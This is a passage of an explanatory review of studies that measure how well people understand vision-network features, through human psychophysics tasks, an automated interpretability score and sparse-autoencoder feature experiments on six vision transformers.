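The scores of about 80% also depended on using extreme test images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were optimised pictures. Units that were easy in the first version were not always easy in the second. People had learned to recognise a unit's strongest responses but not much about how it responds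 to other images.

### Measuring interpretability without people

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images are. For a test photograph q, the program computes

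D(q) = (average similarity to the strongly activating images) − (average similarity to the weakly activating images)

If q₁ is the strongly activating test photograph and q₂ the weakly activating one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (D(q₁) − D(q₂))))

where the constant c makes the results match the range of human scores. Suppose that D is 0.3 for the first photograph and −0.1 for the second, and that c is 6. Then p is about 0.92. If the strongly activating images have nothing visible in common, the two values of D will be similar and p will be close to 0.5. The average over 20 pairs of photographs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

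Other researchers have proposed automated measures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses answers to the two-photograph task to check an earlier index. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures the clarity of a feature's example images separately from the number of distinct meanings they contain, and compares these measures with people's judgements.

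The Machine Interpretability Score closely matches the human data from the two-photograph task. Its correlation with human scores was 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The score also correctly predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard. The researchers picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, then tested 236 people. They found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen units and the low-scoring units harder.

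They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Much of the difference came from how many units were nearly impossible to interpret. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. But accuracy is not the same as size, and within networks, wider layers tended to score higher. This may be because wider layers rely less on superposition, but width is often correlated with other properties, such as a layer's depth.

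In a ResNet-50, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data and then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If they are right, a feature may be hard to understand because it makes a fine distinction. For example, a unit that separates two similar bird species by a subtle combination of markings could look meaningless to someone who doesn't know them.

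### Single units or directions?

All these comparisons between networks use single units, which can mislead if some networks mix features more than others. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with directions in a ResNet-50 and a 16-layer VGG. They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table A of a layer's activity, with one row per image, as

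A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

Each column of D is a direction, and Z records how strongly each image activates it. In three experiments, 481 people gave 16,835 answers in versions of the two-photograph task. They recognised what the top-activating images had in common more reliably for directions than for units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

People found the ResNet-50 easier to understand than VGG when they judged directions but not when they judged single units, because the ResNet-50's directions were spread over more units. This weakens the evidence from the nine-network study, since a larger network could have clearer features that aren't visible in single units.

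*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* likewise found that AlexNet's units were harder to interpret than its principal components. But when Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automated score to two versions of sparse autoencoders, they found no systematic advantage. The benefit may depend on the method, the network or the test.

### Solving the task by elimination

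The two-photograph task has another weakness. If the weakly activating images all show corn, a participant can reject a test photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness directly in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

The researchers repeated the task for two networks from the 2023 study, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored above the expected 50%.

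| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the control experiment | 62 | 46 |
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23 | 26.4 |

The ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand, but subtracting each network's baseline reverses the order. The reversal depends on the method of correction, though. Suppose instead that people understand a unit on a share u of trials and score at the baseline b on the rest. Then

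score = u + (1 − u) × b

which gives u = 57.5% for the ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer, practically a tie. Either way, the published lead of three points is not evidence that the ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

Elimination can't explain every earlier result, because photographs also beat optimised pictures when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, with nothing to rule out. But the automated score reproduces the two-photograph task, including its weakly activating images, so it may also reward elimination.

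### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks without a wrong photograph to eliminate. They applied them to six vision transformers. Two had learned from labels, and four were foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve many purposes: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from pictures with captions. The procedure was the same for each model:

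1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's final layer. The dictionary had 3,840 features for the smallest model and 7,680 for the others.
2. Take 559 ImageNet photographs, one from each of 559 broad classes, and find the three features that matter most to the model's classification of each. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.
3. Show participants a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where in those photographs it responds.
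4. Ask them either to click on the place in a new photograph where the feature should respond, or to describe the feature in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

A click's score depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the average. The score is

0.5 × p/m if p is less than m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

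If 60% of pixels are below average, clicking a pixel that ranks above 90% of the others scores 0.875, and clicking one that ranks above only 30% scores 0.25. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, although random clicks would average 0.45 in this example.

They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. A CLIP model measured plausibility by how well the words matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most. Descriptions of unrelated features scored 0.19. A language model measured agreement by how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

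The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives median scores and average confidence. Pointing is scored on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
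| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the similarly sized ViT-B trained on labels on pointing and both measures of description. Because the tasks are so different, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. But the researchers selected features for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, which may favour models trained to assign labels.

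The size of the gap in pointing scores also depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B was still first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of dictionary mattered less. When they considered only features that reappeared in a second autoencoder, no model's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points.

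People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. In the 2023 study, confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when people saw photographs, but this was true of at most two networks when they saw optimised pictures. A picture can apparently make people feel they understand a feature without helping them much.

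### Which models have understandable features?

To look for an explanation, Colin and colleagues compared the models' scores with other properties. One was locality, or how far a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they measured it as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, H is 0 if all are equally active, about 0.59 if two are equally active and the others are zero, and 1 if only one is active.

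They also measured how well each model's similarity judgements matched people's. Some judgements were coarse comparisons between broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and others were fine comparisons within a category, such as how alike two species of butterfly are. The table gives correlations across the six models.

| Property of the model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
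|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS dataset | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity, Levels dataset | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity, NIGHTS dataset | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity, Levels dataset | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation score | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

Models with more local features were easier to understand, and so were models that grouped things into broad categories much as people do. Matching people's fine judgements made no clear difference. A model can therefore be good at fine distinctions without having features that people find easy to point to or describe.

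Locality is a plausible explanation because a small active region gives people something definite to look at. DINOv3, whose training preserves differences between patches, had more understandable features than DINOv2 on all three measures, although the two models differ in other ways too. However, Zimmermann and colleagues had found almost no relationship between the local contrast of a convolutional unit's activation and how well people understood the unit, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. Locality may help explain differences between whole transformers even if it doesn't predict which individual units people can understand.

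With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlations for locality and the THINGS dataset do, but the researchers tested more than 30 correlations, so one or two could have passed by chance. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to task performance, but a relationship is hard to dismiss with so small a sample, and the correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility narrowly missed the threshold. The data show no sign that better performance makes features clearer, but they don't rule out that it makes them less clear. The researchers also note that locality and coarse similarity may go together, in which case six models are too few to separate their effects.

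The study compares model sizes only once, between the two models trained on labels. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S and scored 5.7 points higher on pointing. Its agreement was also higher, but plausibility was practically the same. ViT-B's dictionary also had twice as many features, so the improvement in pointing may not be due to the model's size.

Colin and colleagues tested only the final layer of each model, so their results don't show whether earlier features are easier to understand. The five larger models each have roughly 86 million parameters, and the largest network in the 2023 study had 89 million. These experiments don't show whether people can understand the features of models with billions of parameters. DINOv3 Base was distilled from a model with 6.7 billion, but participants saw only the smaller model's features.
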